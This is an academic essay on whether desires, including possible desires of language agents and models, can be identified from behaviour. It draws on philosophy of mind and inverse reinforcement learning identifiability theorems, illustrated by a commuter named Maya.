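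The two-part theorist still has to explain what makes an inner representation stand for one thing and not another. If that explanation appeals only to the subject's dispositions to act, the objection can be raised again. Behaviour can still be good evidence about a desire's object, even if the object does not consist in behaviour. Fodor requires the everyday generalisations to be largely true, so if a state that supposedly represented a party regularly led someone to hide in the woods, we would have to doubt that it was a desire for a party.

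Stalnaker's definition is meant as a full analysis of desire, so it leaves nothing for another theory to add. On his definition, two desires with all the same dispositions would be the same desire. He could try adding dispositions to have other mental states, such as a tendency to daydream about mangoes. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that Stalnaker also identifies those states by their role in explaining behaviour, so it is unclear how much they would help to distinguish desires independently of behaviour.

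David Lewis's 1972 account relies even more on functional role and draws on more material, since it starts from the platitudes that everybody accepts about the mind. For example, somebody who wants tea and believes there is tea in the cupboard tends to open the cupboard, seeing tea there tends to produce the belief, and drinking tea tends to end the want. We then replace the mental words with variables to get what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence: there are states *x* and *y* such that somebody in both tends to open the cupboard, seeing tea there tends to produce *y*, and drinking tea tends to end *x*. Wanting tea is whatever state plays the part of *x*.

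The full list of platitudes would also cover disappointment, pleasure and attention. Lewis could therefore distinguish two desires Maya might have that lead to the same actions but to different feelings when she finds the passenger's seat empty. If two supposed desires matched in all these respects too, he could not tell them apart by their roles. He has to answer the objection for such a pair, whereas Fodor can leave it to the theory of representation.

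### The tennis server and the man with the radios

Many of the standard counterexamples to the action-based theory describe people who have the right dispositions but seem to have no desire at all. These cases concern the attitude type, that is, whether a state is a desire, rather than what a desire is for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player. He believes that he will double fault if he serves in a certain way, and this belief makes him so anxious that he becomes disposed to serve that way. He doesn't want to double fault. Unlike the woman's stuttering, which the theory could exclude, his serve comes from a belief about its effects.

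But it isn't obvious that the nervous player meets the theory's condition, which requires a disposition to do *whatever* he believes is likely to produce a double fault. If he learned that stepping over the baseline as he serves would produce one, he would have an easy new way to double fault if he wanted to, but if he were merely nervous he would probably keep his feet where they are. Someone whose nerves drove him to use every way of failing that he noticed would meet the condition, but it would also be less clear that no part of him wanted to lose.

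Another reply is that desires have the function of producing action, as hearts have the function of pumping blood. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend theories of this kind. The player's belief about his serve does lead to a double fault, but causing one is not the function of such beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is a good answer to Stampe but a poor one to philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon, who hold that judging an act to be good can itself move a person to do it. Moving people to act might well be one function of such judgements, in which case the theory would count them as desires.

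Nobody disputes that the player's state is about double faulting. The question is whether he wants to double fault or merely dreads it. Even a perfect answer to Stampe would not help us decide whether Maya wants punctuality or company, since both are clearly desires.

Warren Quinn's Radioman is disposed to turn on radios, but he takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. Arpaly and Schroeder, who hold a learning-based theory of desire, deny that he has a desire, because a bare disposition to act need not involve the brain's reward system in the right way. Pober concedes that one might worry about an otherwise identical Radioman whose reward system produced the right signal whenever he turned on a radio.

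Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, offers a way to soften the disagreement. Following L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood, he distinguishes behavioural desire, which is simply being motivated to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which involves finding the prospect attractive. President George H. W. Bush said of a budget compromise with the Democrats, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". He was motivated to compromise but had no enthusiasm for it. Radioman likewise has a behavioural desire but no attitudinal one. The action-based theory might then be a sufficient account of behavioural desire but at most part of an account of attitudinal desire.

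Even if Radioman felt some enthusiasm, that would not settle what he was enthusiastic about. If his face lights up whenever a radio comes on, he may want the radio to be on, or he may want the room not to be silent. We could find out more by giving him a silent radio with a glowing dial, but that is a further test, and we can't predict its result from his general liking for radios.

An example Pober takes from Arpaly and Schroeder has the same gap. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, makes the right step, his partner smiles, and his brain responds with a learning signal. On their theory, Juan plausibly wants the smile as an instance of her approval, which he wants for its own sake. But the same signal would also fit a man who simply liked her smile. To tell which is true of Juan, one would have to see how his brain responded to approval without a smile, or to a smile he knew was meant for somebody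 else.

### Whether language agents have desires

Most of the argument about desires in AI has also been about attitude type. It centres on language agents, which are AI systems that combine a large language model with memory, planning and the ability to act. The usual example is the inhabitants of Smallville, one of whom planned a Valentine's Day party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories imply that such agents have desires. They think Fodor's conditions fit especially well, because a sentence in the agent's memory that states a goal has a meaning and affects what the agent does roughly as everyday psychology would predict. They remark that these agents have a language of thought, which is English. Theories that require only dispositions, or behaviour that an interpreter can make sense of, place fewer requirements on an agent's inner workings, so an agent that satisfies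 Fodor's conditions should satisfy them too. Pleasure-based theories are an exception if AI systems cannot be conscious. Another is psychofunctionalism, which takes the functional role of desire from the science of the human mind and so may exclude anything built very differently.

Patrick Butlin replied in "The agency in language agents". His abstract on PhilPeople begins with the worry that language agents may not be agents, because they choose their outputs by querying a language model. According to the course slides in Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin grants that the Smallville characters are agents and that they represent their goals, but he doubts that those goals are desires. He uses Radioman to argue that a state can combine with beliefs to cause action without being a desire, and he proposes two further requirements for desire.

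One of Butlin's requirements for desire is that the agent must choose its actions by practical reasoning, which succeeds only if the chosen actions serve the agent's objectives. Training teaches a language model to predict the next word, and Butlin treats it as an empirical question whether the model has also learned to reason about means and ends. His other requirement is that an agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. A person whose desires conflict gets frustrated and may give one of them up, and her activities strengthen some desires and let others fade. Butlin thinks the Smallville characters have nothing like this, because their designers gave them their goals and they reflect on their memories without revising those goals.

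Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the same characters a little differently, saying that a character's initial goals can evolve and that its reflections include general conclusions about its values. So part of the disagreement is about how Smallville works. Even if Butlin is right about that, I doubt that a coherent history is necessary for desire. If a man woke from an operation with a sudden longing to sail, we would be surprised, but we would still say that he wanted to sail. Butlin's requirement is more plausible for an agent's desires as a whole than for each one separately. Shea (2026) supports something close to that version in *Representation and Agency*, arguing that engineers who want to build AI agents will have to give them capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this.

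Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, challenges both Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's theory and their factual claims about language agents. Bradley argues that a careful look at the agents' behaviour and architecture raises doubts about whether they have the relevant mental states. This challenges the claim that language agents easily satisfy the less demanding theories, which rely on an agent's having the right pattern of behaviour. The dispute matters for whether AI systems have interests of their own. However, the Smallville characters used as examples ran on GPT-3.5, and a verdict on them need not hold for agents built on later models.

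Suppose that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, and the party planner has desires. It may want the party to take place, to see its neighbours, or to carry out whatever its description tells it to do. Any of these desires would lead it to invite the town and ask for suggestions. We could tell some of them apart by having every neighbour arrive a day early, or by deleting the party from the description halfway through the week. We can't predict what the agent would do then from any of the general arguments about whether it has desires. We also wouldn't need to settle those arguments before running the tests. Butlin doubts that the agent has desires but accepts that it represents a goal, and we can ask what that goal is.

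In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly ask two separate questions about language models without the added software: whether they have inner representations, and whether they have dispositions to act. On a two-part view like Fodor's, both would matter to whether a model had a desire, and what the desire was for would depend on what the representations stood for.

### How much a passed test is worth

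If N(*p*) is a necessary condition for desiring *p*, then anybody who fails to meet it does not desire *p*. Meeting it proves much less, because people with other desires may meet it too. How far it supports a desire for *p* over a desire for *q* depends on how probable the result was under each. We can write this as a rule for updating the odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if she desires *p* ÷ probability of the result if she desires *q*)

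Suppose Maya wants either to be on time or to sit near the passenger, and we initially think the two equally likely. Suppose also that she oversleeps or gets distracted on about one morning in ten. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the choice of test matters.

| What we observe | Probability if she wants to be on time | Probability if she wants to sit near him | Chance that she wants to be on time, afterwards |
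|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the 8.10 on an ordinary morning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| She takes the 8.10 after learning that he has switched to the 8.40, which arrives late | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

On the ordinary morning, Maya does what we would expect if she wanted to be punctual, but we learn nothing about which desire she has. Even a hundred ordinary mornings would not change the odds. On the other morning, the ratio is nine to one in favour of punctuality, because a person who wanted company would probably have waited. The evidence is stronger on that morning because her behaviour is unlikely under the rival desire. Its probability in the punctuality column is 0.9 on both mornings.

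The result also depends on the starting odds. If we had thought there was only a 5% chance that she wanted to be on time, the same separating case would raise that chance to about 32%, and company would still be the more likely aim.

Failures are less decisive in practice than the logic suggests, because a tester sees actions and has to infer dispositions. If Maya misses the 8.10 on an ordinary morning, she may have overslept. Missing it has a probability of 0.1 on both hypotheses, so it doesn't favour either. To rule out a desire completely, we would have to show that the disposition was missing and that the desire requires it.

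A recent experiment on language models illustrates both points. When researchers ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of people or animals, the choices form a consistent ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models would also work for the outcomes they ranked highly. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of AI judges then compared 8,400 pairs of entries. In each pair, one entry was written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third, and the judges did not know which was which.

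Excluding ties, entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after an appeal to try as hard as possible beat entries written without one 76.8% of the time.

If a system that wants an outcome must write better whenever it thinks better writing will bring that outcome about, these models did not want the outcomes they had ranked highly. But a model could want an outcome and still fail this test, for instance if it thought the sponsor was made up. A reader of the researchers' own summary, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, raised that possibility. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes, presented in the same way, did affect the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion. This makes it harder to attribute the failure to such disbelief, so it is reasonable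 to count the result as evidence against motivating desires of this kind, though the researchers do not claim it proves the models have none.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to point the other way. It found a strong correlation between how motivated models said they were and both their effort and their performance. In the discussion of Zhou and Ackerman's summary, their side replied that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. If so, we should expect much the same correlation whether or not the model wants anything, and the finding is closer to one of Maya's ordinary mornings. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. Even so, if the promise of saving 60 giant pandas had improved an essay about bike lanes, we still wouldn't have known whether the model wanted the pandas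 saved or wanted to please a sponsor who did.

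## What can be proved about reading goals from behaviour

A result changes the odds between two desires only if it is more probable under one than the other. For some pairs of desires, no such result exists, no matter how long a tester watches or how cleverly she arranges the situation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved several theorems about which pairs these are. The theorems make different assumptions about what the subject believes, how well she reasons and what the tester can change, and those assumptions largely determine whether a theorem applies to Maya at the bus stop.

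### Lewis's swapping argument

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) considered an interpreter who may revise all of a subject's beliefs and desires together. He represented an interpretation as two functions over possible worlds, which are complete histories of everything, including details nobody ever discovers.

The function *C* gives each world a probability. It represents how the subject would form beliefs. After evidence E, she drops the worlds that conflict with E and scales up the rest in proportion. The function *V* gives each world a score for how desirable it is, and represents her basic values. How strongly she favours an action B after evidence E is then the average score of the worlds in which she has that evidence and does B, weighted by their probabilities:

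D(B given E) = Σ C(w)V(w) ÷ Σ C(w), with both sums over the worlds w in which she has evidence E and does B

*C* and *V* rationalise action B after evidence E if no alternative action has a higher D. They fit the subject if, whatever evidence she might receive, they rationalise what she would then do. Fit therefore depends partly on how she is disposed to act on evidence she never gets. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, calls her dispositions to act on different possible evidence her evidence-counterfactual dispositions.

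Lewis calls two worlds equivalent when they are alike in the subject's evidence and behaviour. Equivalent worlds form classes. If she has evidence E and does B in one member of a class, she has E and does B in all of them, so the sums always run over whole classes. Writing C(K) for the total probability of a class K, and A(K) for the probability-weighted average of *V* within it, we get:

D(B given E) = Σ C(K)A(K) ÷ Σ C(K), with both sums over the classes K in which she has evidence E and does B

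The formula depends only on the total and the average of each class, so we can swap both the probabilities and the values of two equivalent worlds without changing any D.

Suppose Maya passes a tin collecting money for a stranger abroad. She will never learn what becomes of him, and she thinks the charity is as likely to be a front for a violent gang as to be genuine.

| World | Probability | Value before the exchange | Value after the exchange |
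|---|---|---|---|
| She gives, and the stranger gets a meal | 0.25 | 10 | −10 |
| She gives, and the gang hurts the stranger | 0.25 | −10 | 10 |
| She keeps her coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Before the exchange, giving the coin away scores (0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × −10) ÷ 0.5, which is 0. The exchange swaps the two terms in the bracket, so the score is still 0. Keeping the coin scores 1 both times, so she keeps it. Her later choices also stay the same, because she could never have evidence that rules out the first world and leaves the second. She therefore behaves the same way on both interpretations, even though she wishes the stranger well on one and wishes him harm on the other.

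The case is more striking when the probabilities differ. Let the meal have probability 0.4 and value 10, and the harm probability 0.1 and value −10. Giving then scores (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × −10) ÷ 0.5 = 6, and Maya gives. Now swap both the probabilities and the values, so that the harm has probability 0.4 and value 10, and the meal has probability 0.1 and value −10. Giving still scores 6. Maya has changed from a kind woman who trusts the charity to a cruel one who is fairly sure it is a front, but she still gives the same coin. Asking her wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because her answer is part of her behaviour and so is the same in both.

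Suppose next that the charity sometimes sends donors a photograph of the person they helped. A world with a photograph is not equivalent to a world without one, so the exchange can't move values between them. Under the cruel interpretation, Maya must either want strangers to suffer unless she gets a photograph, or believe that the photographs are fakes. Both possibilities are odd, but they still fit her behaviour. Lewis concluded that fitting the behaviour isn't enough to choose an interpretation, and that we also need to presume that people believe and want reasonable and fairly natural things.

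He admitted that his picture was drastically simplified. It leaves out intentions, changes in a person's basic values and the limits of her logical ability, among other things. He conjectured that the argument would survive if they were included, but he didn't prove it. On Elliott's reconstruction, Lewis's condition also requires that when evidence moves a subject from one state to the next, the interpretation of the second state must come from updating the interpretation of the first on that evidence. This doesn't block the exchange, because updating Maya's beliefs and then exchanging the two worlds gives the same result as exchanging the worlds and then updating.

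The argument is only a limited problem for Maya's two desires, because she notices whether she is late and who is sitting next to her. Her evidence differs between a world where she is late in the passenger's company and one where she is punctual without him, so the two worlds belong to different classes and their values cannot be exchanged. The exchange could only affect something she would never detect, such as whether the man beside her is the passenger or his identical twin. But the argument still applies to some desires people care about a good deal. Parents want their children to thrive after they themselves are dead, and people want their friends to be loyal, not merely to seem so.

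### Caring a lot and expecting a little

A second kind of exchange works even on things the subject does notice. In the usual model of choice under uncertainty, a person's choices depend on the utility of each action in each state of the world, multiplied by how probable she thinks that state is. If the utility of an outcome may differ from state to state, we can raise the probability of a state and lower all the utilities in it by the same factor without changing any choice.

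During the roadworks, Maya can lose some sleep to take the 7.50 and arrive on time, or take the 8.10 and arrive late. Being late matters only if her manager checks the time.

| Interpretation | Bus | Utility if the manager checks | Utility if the manager doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a check 0.1 | 7.50 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| | 8.10 | −20 | 0 | −2 |
| Chance of a check 0.5 | 7.50 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −1 |
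| | 8.10 | −4 | 0 | −2 |

Maya takes the 7.50 on either interpretation. On the first, she dreads something she thinks unlikely, and on the second, she mildly dislikes something she thinks as likely as not.

A tester might offer Maya a bet that pays £3 if the manager checks and costs £1 if he doesn't. If a pound is worth the same to her on both kinds of morning, she should refuse if she thinks the chance of a check is 10%, because 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 is negative, and accept if she thinks it is 50%. But under the second interpretation, money is also worth nine times as much to her on mornings without a check, so she would refuse even at 50%. That is hard to believe, but none of her choices could contradict it. To measure her confidence separately, the tester has to assume that at least one prize is equally valuable to her on both kinds of morning.

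A version of this problem arises in travel research. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, points out that choices reveal payoffs only under assumptions, including assumptions about what the traveller knew and which options she had. If the model leaves out something relevant, the estimated reward can reflect her beliefs as well as her goals. An analyst who wrongly assumed that Maya knew the passenger's new timetable would mistake her ignorance for indifference to him.

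But the rescaling multiplies utilities by positive numbers, so two outcomes that are equally good in some state remain equally good. If it makes no difference to Maya, in any state, whether the passenger is on her bus, no rescaling will represent her as wanting his company. The trade-off therefore makes it hard to measure how much she wants to sit near him, but it doesn't prevent us from finding out whether she wants to at all.

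### Reward shaping

Computer scientists call the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its choices inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The agent tries to get the largest total, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The researcher sees the agent's policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and tries to infer the reward function from it. The trivial reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all policies equally good.

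Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a much less obvious family of rivals. They wanted to help artificial agents learn faster by adding extra rewards along the way, without changing what the agents would finally learn to do. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, known as its potential. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the new reward is:

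R′ = R + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose Maya's world has three states: home, the bus stop and the office. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The original reward function gives her 10 for moving from the stop to the office and 0 for everything else. The potential is 10 at the stop and 0 at home and the office.

| Move | Original reward R | Added term | New reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to stop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
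| Stop to office | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait at the stop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Stop back to home | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R and R′ give the same total in each of three cases, although R looks like the reward function of someone who wants to get to work and R′ like that of someone who wants to get to the bus stop. If she goes straight to the office, the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R′. If she waits for one step at the stop on the way, it is 8.1. If she walks to the stop and then goes home for good, it is 0.

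The totals agree because the potentials cancel along the route. Each move adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next move subtracts the same amount. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route from there. When the process ends after a fixed number of steps, the final potential must be zero for this to work. Otherwise Maya could finish the day at the stop and keep the 9.

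Changing her surroundings does not separate R from R′ either. Suppose the office shuts for good. A person who wanted to be at the bus stop for its own sake would still go there. Under R′, Maya would get 9 for arriving and then lose 1 at every step, for a total of 9 − 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. The later losses cancel the 9 if she never reaches the office, so going to the stop would be no better than staying in bed, just as under R. It therefore seems better to regard R and R′ as two ways of writing down one desire than as two desires that behaviour cannot separate.

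Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from shaping and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, any change to a reward function can alter the best policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environments. A reward for punctuality and a reward for the passenger's company differ by more than shaping, because they favour different behaviour on the morning he takes a late bus. To tell them apart, the tester has to bring about a case like this.

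Watching for longer is not enough to identify a goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that many reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, for several kinds of data including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exactly which rewards remain possible under one common model of a slightly random agent. If the starting conditions and the effects of actions never change, the data cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by reward shaping or in situations the agent never reaches. Maya's ordinary mornings are of this kind. She is never late beside the passenger, so the records of those mornings are consistent with her valuing that situation highly or not at all.

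### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much a tester gains from being able to change the subject's environment. They separated ambiguity that no experiment could remove from ambiguity that remains only because too few experiments have been run. The first kind includes the trivial zero reward and the choice of units and zero point. For example, a subject behaves the same whether we record her rewards as 1, 2, 3, 4 or as 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1.

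One of their examples is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a spot *x*. It may want only to reach *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at another spot *y* that it happens to pass. A second maze, with the walls elsewhere, shows that *y* is rewarding too. A third shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. Together, the mazes reveal how much *y* is worth relative to *x*, which no amount of watching the agent in the first maze would reveal.

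Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can arrange any connections between a fixed set of states can recover the whole reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from its units and zero point. The experimenter first finds the best state by elimination, having the agent choose repeatedly between staying in one state and moving to another. She finds the worst state in a similar way. She then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until she finds where the agent switches from one to the other. Since she can test many states at once and each round halves the uncertainty, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

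Maya can arrive on time or late, with the passenger or without him. Assume that the best outcome for her is arriving on time with him and the worst is arriving late without him. We offer her a choice between arriving late with him for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. If she cares only about punctuality, she will take the gamble at any probability above zero, because arriving late with him is no better for her than arriving late alone. If she cares only about the passenger, she will refuse it at any probability below one. If she switches to the gamble at a probability of 0.3, his company accounts for three tenths of the difference in value between her worst and best outcomes. Halving the range of possible switching points about ten times locates hers to within a thousandth.

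This is the most encouraging theorem for the tester, but it assumes a lot. The agent must choose optimally in every environment, so it must understand how each new one works. Its rewards must stay the same across environments. The tester must also be able to set up any connections she likes, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic. For example, we can't arrange for Maya to have a probability of exactly 0.3 of being both punctual and near the passenger, and also ensure that she believes it.

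The theorem also requires rewards to depend on states, not moves, which is how it avoids the problem of shaping. R′ gives Maya 9 for reaching the stop from home but −1 for being there a step later, so no single number for the stop could reproduce it. If rewards can depend on moves or actions, the ambiguity returns. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers both cases for a fixed environment. Rewards that depend on both state and action are open to shaping however rich the data, while rewards that depend on state alone are determined up to a constant if the effects of actions meet a certain condition.

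Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square gave a simulated agent a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. When the experimenter used a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They got good results by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

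Maya's case shows why the varied mazes help. Suppose her reward is *a* for being punctual plus *b* for sitting near the passenger. On ordinary mornings the 8.10 gives her both and the alternatives give her neither, so her choice shows only that *a* + *b* is positive. When the passenger moves to a late bus, her choice shows which of *a* and *b* is larger. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if the options there never differ in some respect that matters to the reward. We may not need to remove all the ambiguity, though. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the ones used for learning differ enough in how actions lead to results, even if the true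 reward remains partly unknown.

### Subjects who may be irrational

All of these results assume that the subject pursues her goals competently, or almost competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and confusion. An observer who knows her policy perfectly looks for a pair of *p* and R such that *p*(R) is that policy.

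Every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line. For any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function we feed into it, so any R will do. For Maya, who always takes whichever bus gets her to work on time, the possible pairs include these:

| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To be punctual | Sensibly | Takes the punctual bus |
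| To be late | Always chooses what would best serve the opposite aim | Takes the punctual bus |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Takes the punctual bus |
| To sit near the passenger | Follows the same fixed routine, whatever she wants | Takes the punctual bus |

Testing an agent in more environments does not help identify its goal, because the policy may already specify what the agent does in every environment. A woman who wants to be late but plans in a way that defeats her aim will act like a sensible woman who wants to be on time. She will take the tram when the bus breaks down, and she will turn down an offer of £50 to stay in bed if the sensible woman would.

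Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible account, when a pair's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can turn any pair into its reversed twin by flipping the signs of the reward and the planner, which takes very little code. The fixed routine is simpler still. Any pair that yields Maya's policy already contains the information needed to work out that policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that ignores what she wants, so the pairs in which she wants nothing are always among the simplest.

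These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though somebody could design a language in which the true account of Maya took one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that the sensible account is longer than its rivals. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful account of a person's planning would have to record the size of every such bias. They conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already.

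How serious this result is depends on one's theory of desire. The action-based theory excludes the reversed pair by definition, since a woman who reliably avoids whatever she thinks would make her late doesn't, on that theory, want to be late. Lewis's condition of fit excludes it too, because it requires her actions to be the best by her own values. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks of desires as inner states that may guide action well or badly. But it is also a problem for action-based theorists, because they accept that people sometimes bungle, and if Maya misses her bus, we can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she bungled or had changed her mind.

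### Predicting choices in new situations

A good theory of what somebody wants should help predict what they will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how far past behaviour makes such prediction possible. They assume that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where we have observed it. We see the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, and then try to predict what it will do when one of the circumstances changes.

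Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the population it has data on, treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40%. Doctors then plan to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues constructed two models of the world that match every observed frequency exactly but give different predictions for these new patients.

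| The system's model | Success of treatment 0 in new patients | Success of treatment 1 in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. The old data do not indicate which model the system has, but they narrow the possible range of the advantage it sees in treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range still includes zero, so we cannot rule out either choice. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range further. But if the system learns only that blood pressure now works differently, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.

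So far we have assumed we know what the system is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also considered a system that has come to pursue its own notion of health, which is only correlated with the measured one. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measurement are also healthy by the system's notion, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two are related, the range returns to −1 to 1, and we can't use the past record to predict the new choice.

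We likewise can't tell from Maya's ordinary mornings what she would do if the passenger changed his bus. This limits prediction but not testing, because a situation in which the rival accounts predict different choices can be used to test between them. Given the result about unspecified changes, though, the tester needs to specify what has changed. If Maya hears only that "something is different about the buses today", almost any choice would be consistent with either desire.

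Behaviour cannot settle some questions about an agent. Bellot and colleagues define an AI system as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. They proved that no behaviour could show that a system fails this standard or comes close to meeting it. This is because nobody observes how the same person would have done as a member of the other group, a reason similar to the one in Lewis's argument.

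### How much an observation can reveal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) quantifies what an observer can learn about a person's goal. The goal is one of a known list, and the person acts alongside a robot that does not know which one she has. Two goals belong to the same behaviour class if she would act the same way under either of them after every sequence of events that could arise from the starting point. Her goal affects events only through what she does, so someone watching those events can learn at most which class it belongs to.

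Information about a goal can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits. If the hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most one bit on average from seeing which occurs.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the remaining uncertainty into aliasing, where different goals produce the same behaviour, and ambiguity, where different behaviours happen to produce the same events. In Maya's case, we begin with two equally likely desires and therefore one bit of uncertainty. On ordinary mornings both desires belong to one behaviour class, so we learn nothing. If the passenger may switch to the late bus, the desires fall into two classes. Assuming she again slips up on one morning in ten, a single morning after he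 switches gives us about 0.53 bits on average, and more mornings bring the total close to one bit, provided her slips are independent. Repetition reduces ambiguity but not aliasing, which the tester can reduce only by making something possible that was not possible before.

Ambiguity was a much bigger obstacle than aliasing when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations in which a person with one of five goals chooses among eight actions. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal, an observer learned 0.50 on average. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 of the remaining bits and aliasing for only 0.14, although some aliasing occurred in about a third of the situations. The simulation does not show that aliasing is rare among people, because each situation lasted a single step and each goal was one of the possible outcomes, so there were none of the long-standing coincidences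 that make Maya's case hard.

Even a full bit of information helps only an observer who knows which behaviour goes with which goal. In another of their examples, a person pursues one of two goals using a device that delivers the chosen goal nine times out of ten and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Somebody then crosses the wires, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. The outcomes give 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal both before and after the change. An observer who didn't know about the crossed wires would still distinguish the two goals as reliably as before, but would name the wrong one whenever the device delivered anything.

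## Fine differences in content, such as water and H2O

All these theorems describe a goal by the value it gives to states or to whole possible worlds. That distinguishes Maya's two desires, because in some worlds she is punctual without the passenger. But if water is H2O by its nature, as most philosophers now think, every world that contains a glass of water contains a glass of H2O. Any way of scoring worlds therefore gives the same score to getting either one. Yet someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water, and it would be odd to say that she wants H2O.

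### Searle's argument

John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), used this example to argue that the mind depends on consciousness. On his view, people always perceive, believe or want things under some aspects and not others. When Nora is thirsty, she thinks of what she wants as water. She doesn't think of it as H2O, or as the stuff that fills reservoirs, although both descriptions are true of it. Searle's term for this feature of a mental state is "aspectual shape". His argument runs roughly as follows:

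1. Every desire has its object under some aspect, and the aspect is part of what makes it that desire.
2. No facts about behaviour settle the aspect, because any behaviour that seeks water also seeks H2O.
3. Facts about neurons, described as such, don't settle it either.
4. While a desire is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurons and what they do.
5. So an unconscious desire has its aspect only because the brain state could produce a conscious thought with that aspect.

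Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, had already named this conclusion the Connection Principle.

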